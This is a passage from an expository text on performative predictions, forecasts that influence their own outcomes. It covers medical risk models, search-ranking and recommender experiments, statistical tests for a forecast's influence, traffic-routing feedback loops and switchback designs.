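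*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used these forecasts to decide whom to admit, they might have sent asthmatic patients home. A forecast of each patient's risk if sent home would not have misled doctors in this way.

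If a forecast gives a patient's chance of surviving with a particular treatment, doctors can use it to choose treatments without making it false. Choosing radiotherapy for more patients doesn't change how likely each of them is to survive with radiotherapy. The forecast could still influence survival in other ways, for instance if nurses watched patients with bad forecasts more closely.

These models need much better data than ordinary models do. The best source is a large randomised trial of the treatment that recorded each patient's characteristics in detail beforehand. Researchers can also use ordinary hospital records, but only if unconfoundedness and overlap hold. If doctors preferred to give ECMO to patients who looked sturdy, and nobody recorded how sturdy patients looked, the model will exaggerate the benefit of ECMO. If no transplant patients received ECMO, the records can't show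 how they would do on it. Even a trial that measures a treatment's average effect precisely may include too few transplant patients to measure the effect on them.

Balcarcel and colleagues add that the assumptions may hold in one hospital but not in another, and that the calculations may be too demanding for software that advises doctors in real time. The treatment can also be hard to state, because an intensive-care patient may receive dozens of treatments over several days, each depending on how the last one went. A forecast "with ECMO" must therefore also specify the care that follows.

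Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time patients and medical practice may have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues still regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test of a model that predicts outcomes under a stated treatment. A model whose forecasts were all correct would still save nobody if doctors ignored them.

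## Search results and product recommendations: randomised tests

A search engine or online shop can change its output for a small, randomly chosen share of visitors and see within seconds what they click. Randomised tests are much harder to run in hospitals, where assigning risk warnings at random could lead to deaths, and in schools, which would have to wait years to learn who graduated.

### False match scores on a dating site

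The dating site OkCupid gives pairs of users a match percentage, which is a forecast of how compatible they are. In 2014 it disclosed that it had falsified some of these percentages. According to its post *We Experiment on Human Beings*, it told pairs with an actual match of 30 percent that they were a 90 percent match, and they sent each other more first messages. The site also counted conversations, which it defined as exchanges of four messages. For this test, it showed couples who matched at 30, 60 or 90 percent a random rating that was wrong two-thirds of the time, according to The Society Pages' *Does Homogamy Matter* (2014). Equally compatible couples therefore saw different forecasts, which is the overlap that most systems' logs lack.

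Refinery29 (2014) reported that a first message on OkCupid led to a conversation 17 percent of the time between bad matches displayed as good, and 16 percent of the time between good matches displayed as bad. Measuring the forecast's influence requires comparing couples with the same actual match percentage but different displayed ones, and these two groups differed in both. OkCupid found that higher displayed percentages seemed to produce more conversations, although the data were noisier than for first messages. Even comparing couples with the same actual match is flawed, because the display also affected who sent a first message, and someone who writes to a supposed 30 percent match may be unusually keen. Counting conversations per couple, including couples who never wrote, would avoid this problem.

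Forecasts of ratings can influence their targets too. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences* reports three laboratory experiments on whether a system's predicted rating affects people's own ratings. In two of them, people rated television programmes just after watching them. Seeing a predicted rating moved the viewers' ratings towards it. Displaying a forecast of the rating a viewer will enter therefore influences that rating, even if it doesn't change how much the viewer enjoys the programme. Cosley, Lam and colleagues point out in *Is seeing believing* that opinions influenced in this way may be less useful for making recommendations to other people.

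### Performative power

A platform has many possible outputs, so a test of one change doesn't show how much influence it could have. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a measure for this. Performative power is the largest average change in outcomes that a platform can cause by changing its algorithm:

PP = max over a in A of (1/n) Σ E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|.

Here A is a list of changes the platform could make, and the sum runs over n users or searches q. The outcome for q is z₀(q) under the current algorithm and z_a(q) after change a, and E averages over chance. If z is 1 when someone clicks a certain link and 0 otherwise, PP is the largest share of searches in which any single change on the list would alter whether the person clicks it.

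An experiment on one change gives a lower bound on performative power, because another change on the list might have a larger effect and because the experiment compares averages. Gains and losses cancel in those averages, whereas the definition counts the size of each effect, whatever its direction. Suppose a new ranking raises the chance of a click by 0.2 in half of all searches and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average click rate stays the same, but performative power is at least 0.2. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, use this lower bound to draw conclusions about a search engine's power from measured effects on clicks.

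Hardt and colleagues obtained one such bound from an existing study of search advertising. That study used a regression discontinuity and found that showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21 percent increase over the second slot's click rate.

They also proved that performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering people instead of learning from data. If P is the firm's performative power and L is the most its loss can change per unit of change in the data, a model trained on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible. A firm with little performative power therefore has little reason to steer people. Performative power depends on which changes and outcomes an investigator chooses, and it doesn't show whether the influence is harmful.

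### Moving Google's first result

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. Google had moved rival shopping services down its results, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The case depended partly on how much the position of a result affects clicks.

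Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured this with Powermeter, a Chrome extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page, chose one of seven arrangements at random, applied it and revealed the page, in about 40 milliseconds. One arrangement was Google's own. The others swapped two of the top three ordinary results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. If the participant repeated a search or reloaded the page, the extension kept the same arrangement. From September 2023 to January 2024, it collected about 57,000 searches from 85 people.

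Google's first result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place. The researchers give the relative fall as 42 percent in their summary and 44 percent in their detailed results. Moving the result down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, which is well over half. The effect seemed even larger on Microsoft's Bing, but the data included only about 600 Bing searches.

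In each arrangement, the first result received the most clicks. Training a ranking model on those clicks would therefore reinforce the model's existing order, much as retraining can confirm a self-fulfilling credit score. Relevance mattered too, since Google's preferred result got more clicks at the top than other results did when moved there. Without random swaps, Google's logs would mix the effects of position and relevance.

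The largest effects came from combining a lower position with advertisements and shopping boxes. Powermeter could remove the advertisements and boxes but not add them, so the researchers used the page without them as the baseline and calculated how many clicks the first result lost when they were present.

| Change to the page | Fall in clicks on the first result |
|---|---|
| Add shopping box | 23% |
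| Add advertisements and shopping box | 44% |
| Add shopping box and move result down one place | 53% |
| Add both and move result down one place | 66% |

These figures apply only to searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, which made up 3.2 percent of the data. There were fewer than 2,000 of these searches, divided among seven arrangements, so the 66 percent figure is less certain than the effect of a simple swap.

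The effect on a website's total traffic is smaller, because some visitors come by other routes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, with 70 percent of those Google referrals coming while it ranks first or second. If a change removes about 53 percent of the clicks it gets in those top two positions, the site loses 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent of its traffic. The same change in ranking therefore has a smaller effect on the outcome when the forecast is of the site's monthly visitors than when it is of clicks on one search page.

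### What outsiders can and can't test

The researchers needed no access to Google's software, because Powermeter rearranged each page on the participant's own computer after Google had sent it. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) that platforms constantly run experiments but rarely let independent researchers do so. A browser extension lets researchers experiment without the platform's cooperation, but it can change only what its users see, and it may raise legal and ethical problems. On open social networks such as Bluesky, outsiders can also build working recommendation feeds and randomise the recommendations.

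The researchers contacted Powermeter's participants personally or by email, so the sample may not represent search users in general. The extension sent data when someone clicked, so it is poorly suited to detecting changes that lead people to give up without clicking. The analysis also assumes that the arrangement in one search doesn't affect behaviour in later ones, but people who kept seeing bad results might stop trusting the top of the page. The Commission had to end its experiment on Bing after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. Powermeter used milder changes to avoid this, so its results are conservative estimates of what Google could do.

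Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a larger test of this kind on AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows above or among its search results. They recruited 1,065 Americans through a paid research site and followed them for up to two weeks. Their browser extension hid the summaries from one randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for another. Because each person stayed in the same group throughout, the comparison includes any effect that one search has on the next.

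Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it didn't, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38 percent. In the remaining searches, which had no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, so it is unlikely that the groups differed for some other reason. Agarwal and Sen later revised the estimate to 39.8 percent and reported that searches without any click became 34.5 percent more common. The test shows that AI Overviews influence clicks, which matters to anyone forecasting a publisher's traffic, even though an Overview isn't itself a forecast of clicks.

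A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. Many left the study, and some installed other extensions to escape the change. Those who remained clicked on far fewer websites, but they may have been people who visited few websites anyway. Random assignment doesn't keep groups comparable if the treatment affects who stays in the study.

### A test with random predictions

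Powermeter randomised the display of results, not the predictions behind them. The coin-toss test of Gower-Winter and Krempl randomises the predictions themselves. For a prediction such as "will buy" or "won't buy", it works as follows:

1. For each new case, toss a fair coin to choose a prediction of 0 or 1.
2. Use that prediction exactly as the finished system would.
3. Record whether the event happens.
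4. Count events and non-events in the two groups.
5. Apply a chi-squared test, which measures how far the four counts are from what one would expect if the prediction made no difference.

The test squares the difference between each observed count and its expected count, divides the square by the expected count, and adds up the four values. If the total exceeds 3.841, the result is significant at the 5 percent level.

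Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of cases required from this formula. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of the event after predictions of 0 and 1. The required number in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

Suppose 10 percent of customers buy an item after a prediction of 0 and 15 percent after a prediction of 1. The formula gives 3.841 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 336 customers in each group. On average, about 34 customers in the first group and 50 in the second will buy. If the prediction made no difference, we would expect 42 in each. The chi-squared total for the unrounded averages is 3.84, which is the threshold.

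Real counts vary by chance, however, so a shop that tested 336 customers in each group would fall short of the threshold, and miss the effect, about half the time. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025), which examines experiments on the Chinese platform WeChat, describes the common standard as an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at 95 percent confidence. Meeting that standard takes about twice as many cases as the formula gives.

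| Outcome rates | Per group, about even odds | Per group, 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 336 | about 690 |
| 10% and 11% | about 7,200 | about 14,750 |
| 43% and 24% (Google's first result) | about 47 | about 100 |

The last row assumes searches are independent, which is optimistic when many come from the same person. Still, it shows why 85 people were enough to detect the effect of position in Google's search results.

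The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for the effects that a given number of cases is too small to detect. With 1,000 cases in each group and a base rate of 10 percent, this region covers increases below about 2.8 percentage points. By their definition, a test still misses effects at the edge of the region half the time.

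Gower-Winter and Krempl compared the random test with a method that monitors a deployed model for changes in the share of actual events it predicts correctly. In a simulated world where only wrong predictions influence outcomes, the random test was more reliable with a tenth of the data. An accurate model makes few wrong predictions, so the influence rarely showed up, whereas predictions made by coin toss are wrong half the time. The researchers had to reconstruct the competing method from a written description, so they may not have reproduced it exactly.

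### An effect almost too small to find

Gower-Winter and Krempl ran a test on real data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had shown some recommended items in randomly chosen positions. They treated the left and right positions as the two predictions, left out the centre, and used clicks as the outcome. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

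The effect in the men's section was tiny, with a phi coefficient of 0.004. Phi measures the association between two yes-or-no quantities and is zero when there is none. When the researchers drew repeated random samples of 100,000 records, the test detected the effect in only 52 percent of them. This roughly matches their formula, which gives an even chance of detecting an association of 0.004 with about 120,000 cases in each group.

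Clicks were also very rare. In samples of 1,000 with equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks, the detection rate in the men's section rose from 5 to 23 percent. But a shop must still show a very large number of items to collect the hundreds of clicks that such a sample needs.

The researchers used the women's section to check for false detections, which occurred in at most about 4 percent of ordinary samples and 6 percent of those with equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks. Calling these detections false assumes that position had no effect in that section, which a p-value of 0.87 doesn't establish. The two p-values also don't show that men and women respond differently.

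Whether position is a fair stand-in for a prediction depends on how the site uses its predictions. Hardt and colleagues describe recommender systems that score each item and put the highest-scoring ones in the best positions. In such a system, predictions affect customers partly through position, and a small change in scores can swap two items. But predictions also determine which items customers see at all. This effect is probably much larger than the difference between left and right, because customers can't click on items that the site doesn't display. The ZOZOTOWN result covers only the influence of position among items already on the page. It doesn't show that the site's predictions have a negligible influence on clicks, and it doesn't measure purchases.

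### The checkerboard detector

Some influence builds up over time and changes who uses a system. For example, a visitor who likes a recommendation may return or bring friends. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard detection, a test for this kind of influence in data streams, where cases arrive one after another and their mix may change.

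Suppose a shop predicts whether each visitor wants sportswear or formal clothes. The detector assigns predictions by a simple rule, without using the shop's model. For the first 1,000 visits, visitors under forty get "sportswear" and everyone else gets "formal". The detector then swaps the two every 1,000 visits. Within each block of 1,000, it compares the first 100 visits with the last 100 to see whether the share of correct predictions has changed.

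Alternating the predictions separates the system's influence from outside trends. If visitors who receive suitable recommendations return more often, correct predictions become more common during every block. If young people are instead turning to sportswear for their own reasons, the predictions for them become more accurate in the first block but less accurate in the second, when the detector labels them "formal".

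Ordinary drift detectors can't make this distinction. One called ADWIN raises an alarm when the data change. In some simulations without outside drift, it detected influence better than the checkerboard did, but its alarm doesn't identify the cause, because a fashion trend and a feedback loop can change the data in the same way. Another, DDM, raises an alarm when a model's errors increase. It missed the influence in all of the researchers' simulations, because self-fulfilling predictions tend to reduce errors.

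In simulations with no influence, the checkerboard still reported influence in between 0 and 20 percent of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they set the significance threshold at 1 percent for each of two classes, so the rate should be about 2 percent at most. The excess may arise because the test compares changes in the share of correct predictions with changes in the share of wrong ones. When one share rises, the other falls by the same amount, but the statistical test assumes that they are independent. If 10 of 100 systems influenced their users, a detector that caught all 10 but had a 20 percent false alarm rate would also flag about 18 of the other 90, so most of its alarms would be false.

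The detector also needs control over most of the predictions. In one set of simulations, the detection rate fell from 100 to 58 percent when a simple deployed model handled a quarter of the cases instead, and to 4 percent when it handled half. The deployed model had quickly pushed the population into a stable state, leaving no further change to detect. A developer should therefore run the test before deployment or soon after it. The detector also failed on credit-card records in which only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent, and it can mistake an outside change for influence if the change follows the timing of the blocks. The researchers used three real data sets but had to add the influence themselves, so it is still unknown how well the method works on a real system.

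### Effects that cancel or arrive late

Randomised predictions can influence many people without changing the average outcome. Suppose a "recommended for you" label raises purchases from 10 to 15 percent among new customers, who find it helpful, and lowers them from 15 to 10 percent among regular customers, who find it pushy. If the two groups are the same size, 12.5 percent of customers buy with or without the label. A chi-squared test on all customers together would not detect the label's influence, however long the experiment ran.

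Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test assumes the influence is the same for everyone. If the shop thought to divide customers into new and regular, it could test them separately, but it would then need about 690 people with the label and 690 without it in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding each effect. The test also misses part of the influence when users affect one another, as drivers do on a road.

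Delayed outcomes are a bigger problem for purchases, returns and cancelled subscriptions than for clicks. Testing only the cases whose outcomes have arrived is quicker than waiting for all of them, but it can be misleading. Suppose a recommendation leads people to buy a coat this week that they would otherwise have bought next week. After one week, 15 percent of customers who saw the recommendation have bought the coat, compared with 10 percent of those who didn't. After two weeks, the figure is 15 percent in both groups. The recommendation influenced whether customers bought the coat within one week but not whether they bought it within two, so the developer must choose the period before the test starts and apply it to every case.

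### Consent and harm

OkCupid's experiment made many users angry. According to Refinery29, co-founder Christian Rudder replied that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. The Prindle Institute's *Social Media Experiments* notes that the site's terms allowed it to use people's data, but that it did not ask for informed consent to the experiments. The objection is stronger here than for an ordinary test of a page's design, because the site told people something it believed to be false about a matter they cared about.

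In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich and Rudder discuss the complaint that a false low score might have made someone miss a good partner. Rudder replied that the site had afterwards notified every user who sent a message after seeing a false score. But a notice to senders wouldn't reach the people most likely to have missed a partner, those who saw a false low score and never wrote.

Powermeter and the AI Overviews study avoided most of these problems. Participants chose to install the extensions, which reordered or hid material without adding false statements. But people who consent to a study may behave differently because they know they are being watched. For this reason, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded each participant's first four days of data. Agarwal and Sen asked participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and most hadn't noticed the change.

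Even with consent, regulation prevents lenders from randomising scores that set interest rates. A hospital could use a hold-out group instead of random forecasts, but Fybish and Susnjak note that hold-out groups are also difficult for models that predict readmission or death.

Making milder changes to the predictions lowers the risk to each person in a trial, but it can increase the total harm because smaller effects take more people to detect. Suppose a bad outcome has a probability of 10 percent, and a strong change raises it to 15 percent. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting this needs about 690 people in the altered group and causes about 35 extra bad outcomes. If a milder change raises the probability only to 11 percent, the trial needs about 14,750 people in that group and causes about 148 extra bad outcomes.

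Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that if an effect is too subtle to detect without a large trial, and that trial would be too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy the model unless some other method can detect the influence. This standard is demanding because no trial can rule out every small effect. It matters most where cases are few and outcomes are serious. A shop with ten million customers can detect a one-point effect in an afternoon, but a hospital that treats 500 eligible patients a year would need almost sixty years to enrol enough patients for both groups.

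## Travel-time forecasts and traffic routing

A navigation app forecasts how long each possible route will take and recommends one, usually the fastest. If enough drivers follow the recommendation, they slow the road the app forecast to be fast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use traffic as their example of a self-negating prediction, also called a self-defeating forecast. The randomised tests that work for clicks on a search page can miss this influence completely, because drivers who see the forecast share the roads with drivers who don't.

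### How an app predicts travel times

The software divides the road network into short segments. *DuETA* (2022), which describes a system for the Chinese service Baidu Maps, defines a route's travel time as the sum of the times on its segments, which usually number in the hundreds. Queues spread from one segment to the next, so a good forecast also depends on conditions nearby. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that combines information from connected segments. In cities such as Sydney, the model produced over 40 percent fewer bad arrival estimates than the system it replaced.

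Developers train these models on the times that real trips took, which already include any congestion that the app's advice caused.

### Two roads and 2,000 drivers

In a simple example, 2,000 people drive to the same town every morning by one of two roads. Road A takes 20 + 0.01n minutes with n cars on it, and road B takes 25 + 0.01n. If 1,000 drivers start on each, a traffic app shows 30 minutes for A and 35 for B, and some of B's drivers switch to A.

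| Drivers who switch to A | Time on A | Time on B | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 31 | 34 | 32.35 |
| 250 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 600 | 36 | 29 | 34.6 |

When 100 drivers switch, the forecast for A is wrong by a minute, but A is still the faster road. When 600 switch, A becomes the slower road, and each of them would have arrived about seven minutes earlier by staying on B.

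The forecast that survives its own publication is the fixed point at which both roads take equally long:

20 + 0.01n = 25 + 0.01(2,000 − n).

This gives n = 1,250 cars on A and 32.5 minutes on both roads. Traffic engineers call such a split a Wardrop equilibrium, because no driver can save time by changing roads. But the app can't produce this split just by announcing 32.5 minutes for each road. Drivers who see equal times have no reason to switch, so A would still take 30 minutes and B 35. The app would also have to persuade 250 of B's drivers to take A.

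Drivers who react to the latest reported times may never settle at the equilibrium. If 600 app users always choose the road that was faster the day before, they crowd A one day and B the next. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) showed in a mathematical model that widespread use of routing apps can cause such swings, and proposed controlling how strongly drivers react to congestion (*Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*). In the two-road example, if 25 drivers switch for every minute of difference between the roads, each update halves the difference. If 100 switch for every minute, the faster road alternates between A and B, and the difference stays at five minutes.

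The equilibrium is also not the best outcome for drivers as a whole, since their average time is 32.5 minutes, the same as before anyone switched. The lowest possible average is 32.34 minutes, reached when only 125 drivers switch. B is then still two and a half minutes slower than A, so to keep traffic this way, an app would have to recommend the slower road to some users.

### Why a test on individual drivers fails

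Each additional car adds 0.6 seconds to the travel time on a road. Changing the forecast for one driver therefore barely affects road A's travel time, but giving the forecast to every driver can add six minutes. The difference is due to interference, meaning that each driver's forecast affects the other drivers' travel times.

Suppose the company shows the forecast to a randomly chosen share p of drivers, and 60 percent of the B drivers who see it switch to A. Road A then takes 30 + 6p minutes for everyone on it, whether or not they saw the forecast. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, define three quantities that separate what such a test measures from what the company wants to know. Let μT(p) be the average outcome for people in the treatment group when it contains a share p of everyone, and μC(p) the average for the control group. Then

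- the difference the test finds is μT(p) − μC(p);
- the spillover onto the control group is μC(p) − μC(0);
- the total treatment effect is μT(1) − μC(0).

The test finds no difference in travel time on A at any p. The spillover is 6p minutes, and the total effect is 6 minutes.

Comparing whole trips instead of road speeds gives a result in the wrong direction. If 10 percent of drivers see the forecast, A takes 30.6 minutes and B takes 34.4. Of the drivers who see it, 80 percent take A. Trips average 31.4 minutes for the whole group that sees the forecast and 32.5 for everyone else. The company would conclude that the forecast saves each driver more than a minute. But when everyone sees it, the average trip gets about two minutes longer.

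Spang and colleagues found a similar reversal in internet traffic, in an experiment at Netflix. During the pandemic, Netflix had limited the data rate of its videos to relieve congestion, and the researchers wanted to measure the effect. They used two similar, regularly congested links to the same internet provider, and limited 95 percent of viewing sessions on one and 5 percent on the other. The experiment covered about 14 million sessions over five days. Within each link, the limited sessions received data about 5 percent more slowly than the unlimited ones, so an ordinary test would have suggested that the limit made congestion worse. But comparing the mostly limited link with the mostly unlimited one showed that the limit raised speeds by 12 percent. The unlimited sessions on the mostly limited link gained more, 16 percent, because they used the capacity that the others had freed.

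### Randomising whole areas

The company could avoid mixing the two groups on one road by showing forecasts to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. This works if the towns are comparable and few drivers cross between them. If the boundary ran between roads A and B, drivers who switched from B to A would add six minutes to the trip on A and take six off the trip on B. An analyst who used B as the control would estimate an effect of 12 minutes on A, twice the true figure.

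Randomising areas also greatly reduces statistical power, because drivers in one area share the same weather, accidents and roadworks. If the travel times of any two drivers in an area have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 drivers provide about as much information as ten independent ones. An analyst who treated 10,000 drivers in ten towns as independent would report a margin of error about ten times too small.

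Suitable areas can be hard to find. Netflix had thousands of links around the world, but Spang and colleagues found only two suitable for their experiment. Even those two weren't identical, since playback interruptions affected 20 percent more sessions on one than on the other in the week before the experiment.

Companies often introduce a feature in different places at different times, so researchers can compare areas without random assignment. Jerch, La Nauze and Peng studied the introduction of real-time bus and train tracking in Google Maps across 128 transit systems. Three years after a system gained tracking, its ridership per person was 14 percent higher, and survey data showed commuters switching from cars. The estimate depends on the assumption that ridership would otherwise have followed similar trends in places that got tracking early and late. If the estimate is right, bus arrival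 forecasts can also slowly affect road traffic.

### Randomising time periods

A switchback experiment switches a whole area between treatment and control over time, so everyone on the road at a given moment is in the same group. Li, Johari and colleagues explain in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) that the method relies on congestion clearing fairly quickly. Each period has to last long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade.

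These leftover effects are called carry-over. Suppose the company switches the forecast on and off every hour, and after each switch the travel time on road A takes half an hour to move steadily between 30 minutes without the forecast and 36 minutes with it. Road A then averages 34.5 minutes in the hours with the forecast and 31.5 in the hours without it, so the estimated effect is three minutes, half the true one. With four-hour periods, the estimate rises to 5.25 minutes. Discarding the first 30 minutes of every period would give the correct six minutes, but with hourly periods that means discarding half the data.

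Longer periods leave fewer comparisons. A two-week experiment contains 336 one-hour periods but only 84 four-hour ones, so a single accident can spoil a larger part of the experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) derived the schedule that gives the most precise estimate in the worst case. If carry-over lasts two hours, the experimenter should draw a new random assignment every two hours, except in the first and last blocks, which should last four. Before starting, the experimenter therefore needs a good idea of how long carry-over lasts.

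Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, examined earlier experiments on a ride-hailing platform and found that carry-over can reverse an estimated effect as well as shrink it. The estimate changed sign as the treatment continued in 68 percent of the cases they studied. Higher prices at busy times, for example, may put off passengers at first but later attract more drivers, which shortens waits and brings passengers back. A short test could then find the opposite of the lasting effect.

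Xiong and colleagues also found that balancing the treatment across times of day and days of the week was the most useful improvement. An app that happened to show its forecasts mostly at rush hour would appear to cause the rush-hour traffic. They tested possible designs by adding simulated effects to the platform's historical data. The best design used periods of random length, averaging twice the platform's usual length, and reduced the mean squared error by 33 percent.

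Recent work tries to recover some of the lost statistical power. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) randomises over both units and time, so each town, for example, would get its own coin toss for each block of time. This provides more comparisons than switching every town at once, but it again requires that the towns don't affect one another. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the period lengths random and focuses on how to choose their probability distribution.

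### Google's experiment in ten American cities

The best real-world evidence on routing comes from an experiment that Google researchers described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The team selected about 100 often congested road segments in each of ten American cities. On treatment days, they changed how Google Maps' routing software scored trips through those segments, so that alternatives with similar travel times ranked higher. On control days, the software worked as usual. Each city alternated between treatment and control on consecutive days for six months.

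The change altered the recommended route for under 2 percent of observed trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2 percent. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent at the busiest times. According to a news report reproduced in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), the largest gains were in cities such as Los Angeles, where speeds on the targeted highways rose by about 4.6 percent.

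This is close to a do-operation on a forecast. The researchers made the software treat certain roads as worse, and those roads became faster, as one would expect if travel-time forecasts are self-defeating. However, they changed a routing weight inside the software, which may not have been the travel time that drivers saw. They also compared two versions of Google Maps rather than Google Maps with no app, so the result is little evidence of how much the app as a whole affects traffic.

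Alternating by day handles ordinary congestion well, because most queues clear overnight, but it provides few comparisons. Six months of weekdays in ten cities gives about 1,300 city-days, regardless of how many trips people make. If speeds on the targeted roads varied by 5 percent from day to day for unrelated reasons, the estimate for a single city would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and a true effect of 2 percent would be barely detectable. Combining all ten cities would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points. Google's team combined them using a statistical model that shares information between cities and hours.

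Daily switching can't measure responses that take months. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author, warned in the news report that if rerouting eased congestion too much, more people would start driving until the benefit disappeared, and the team kept its changes small partly for this reason. A permanent change might therefore improve speeds less than the experiment suggests.

### How influence changes with the number of users

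The two-road example suggests that a few app users help everyone on average, but many can make traffic worse. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because no company can randomly assign 60 percent of a city's drivers to use its app.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took recommended routes from several real services and varied the share of drivers who followed them from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. In heavy traffic, a low share of users reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but the benefit often shrank or reversed as the share grew. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40 percent of drivers followed Google Maps, and at high adoption they were up to 2.2 percent above the level with no users. In Milan, Google Maps reduced emissions by about a fifth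 even when every driver followed it. The researchers suggest that the cities differed because the recommended routes in Milan led to major roads with little traffic, whereas those in Rome led to roads that were already busy.

These simulations may exaggerate the harm from high adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on future dates, so the recommendations reflected typical traffic and couldn't respond to jams that the simulated drivers caused. A live app could route later drivers around those jams.

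Simulations with live rerouting also find limits to its benefits. In *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues found that simulated traffic flowed best when 30 to 60 percent of drivers changed their routes during the trip. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) used a mathematical model of two routes, checked with a traffic simulator, and found that a high share of app users is likely to lengthen the average trip if most of them follow the advice. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated a network in which travel times on alternative routes became equal once about 17 percent of drivers used an app. The corresponding figure in the two-road example is 25 percent, if app users are spread evenly over both roads and all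 follow the advice. The threshold depends on the roads, so a developer can't assume that one city's threshold applies in another.

Evidence on where the diverted traffic goes is mixed. Cornacchia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which apps moved traffic from highways to local streets, but in their own simulations it moved the other way. The simulated share of emissions on highways and other major roads in Florence rose from 18 percent with no app users to 36 percent when everyone used TomTom's fastest routes or a similar service. In Google's real-world experiment, traffic in Atlanta moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads around the edge of the city. That experiment can't show how often apps send drivers down side streets, because the software favoured alternatives of a similar road type.

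A small launch can therefore give a correct result that later stops being true. If 10 percent of B's drivers follow the app, a well-designed switchback measures a one-minute increase in A's travel time. Once 60 percent follow it, the increase is six minutes, even if nobody has changed the model.

Multiplying the early result by the growth in users may give too low an estimate, because delays on real roads rise faster than traffic. Highway engineers have long used a formula in which delay is proportional to the fourth power of the number of cars. If a road takes 20 minutes to drive when empty and 23 at its rated capacity, 10 percent more cars than that capacity add 1.4 minutes, while 60 percent more add nearly 17, which is 12 times the extra delay from six times as many extra cars.

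An app's influence on travel times can grow while its number of users stays the same, because rival apps may send drivers to the same roads. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes recommended by different services overlapped by 76 percent on average. If a competitor starts sending its users to road A, the road moves closer to capacity, and each driver the first app sends there causes a longer delay than before.

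Developers can look for this growth as they expand a service. Spang and colleagues propose using the gradual roll-outs that companies already do to check whether results for people without the new system change as more people get it. On road A, drivers without the forecast would take 30.6 minutes when 10 percent of drivers have it and 33 minutes when half do. The company would need to compare these times with those in towns where the share of drivers with the forecast stayed constant, since traffic may also have grown for other reasons. It should also record how many drivers were following the advice for each result.

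## Forecasts of stock, house and prediction-market prices

A price forecast can affect the price if other people read it and trade on it, or if the forecaster trades on it without telling anyone. For example, a bank might publish its view that a share is too cheap, which could lead readers to buy it. A fund might keep the same view secret and buy the share itself. Keeping a forecast private therefore isn't enough to stop it from affecting the price.

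A published forecast can be self-fulfilling, self-defeating or without influence, depending on exactly which quantity it predicts. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a trusted analyst publishes a forecast that it will reach $110 in a year. If readers bid it up to $106 within the hour, the forecast has raised that day's price. It has also lowered the return over the following year, because a buyer at $106 gains less than 4 percent if the share reaches $110, rather than the 10 percent available at $100. The forecast may not affect the price in a year's time at all, if that price depends on the company's profits.

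### How an order moves a price

Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. A large buy order uses up the cheapest offers, so the buyer pays more for the rest.

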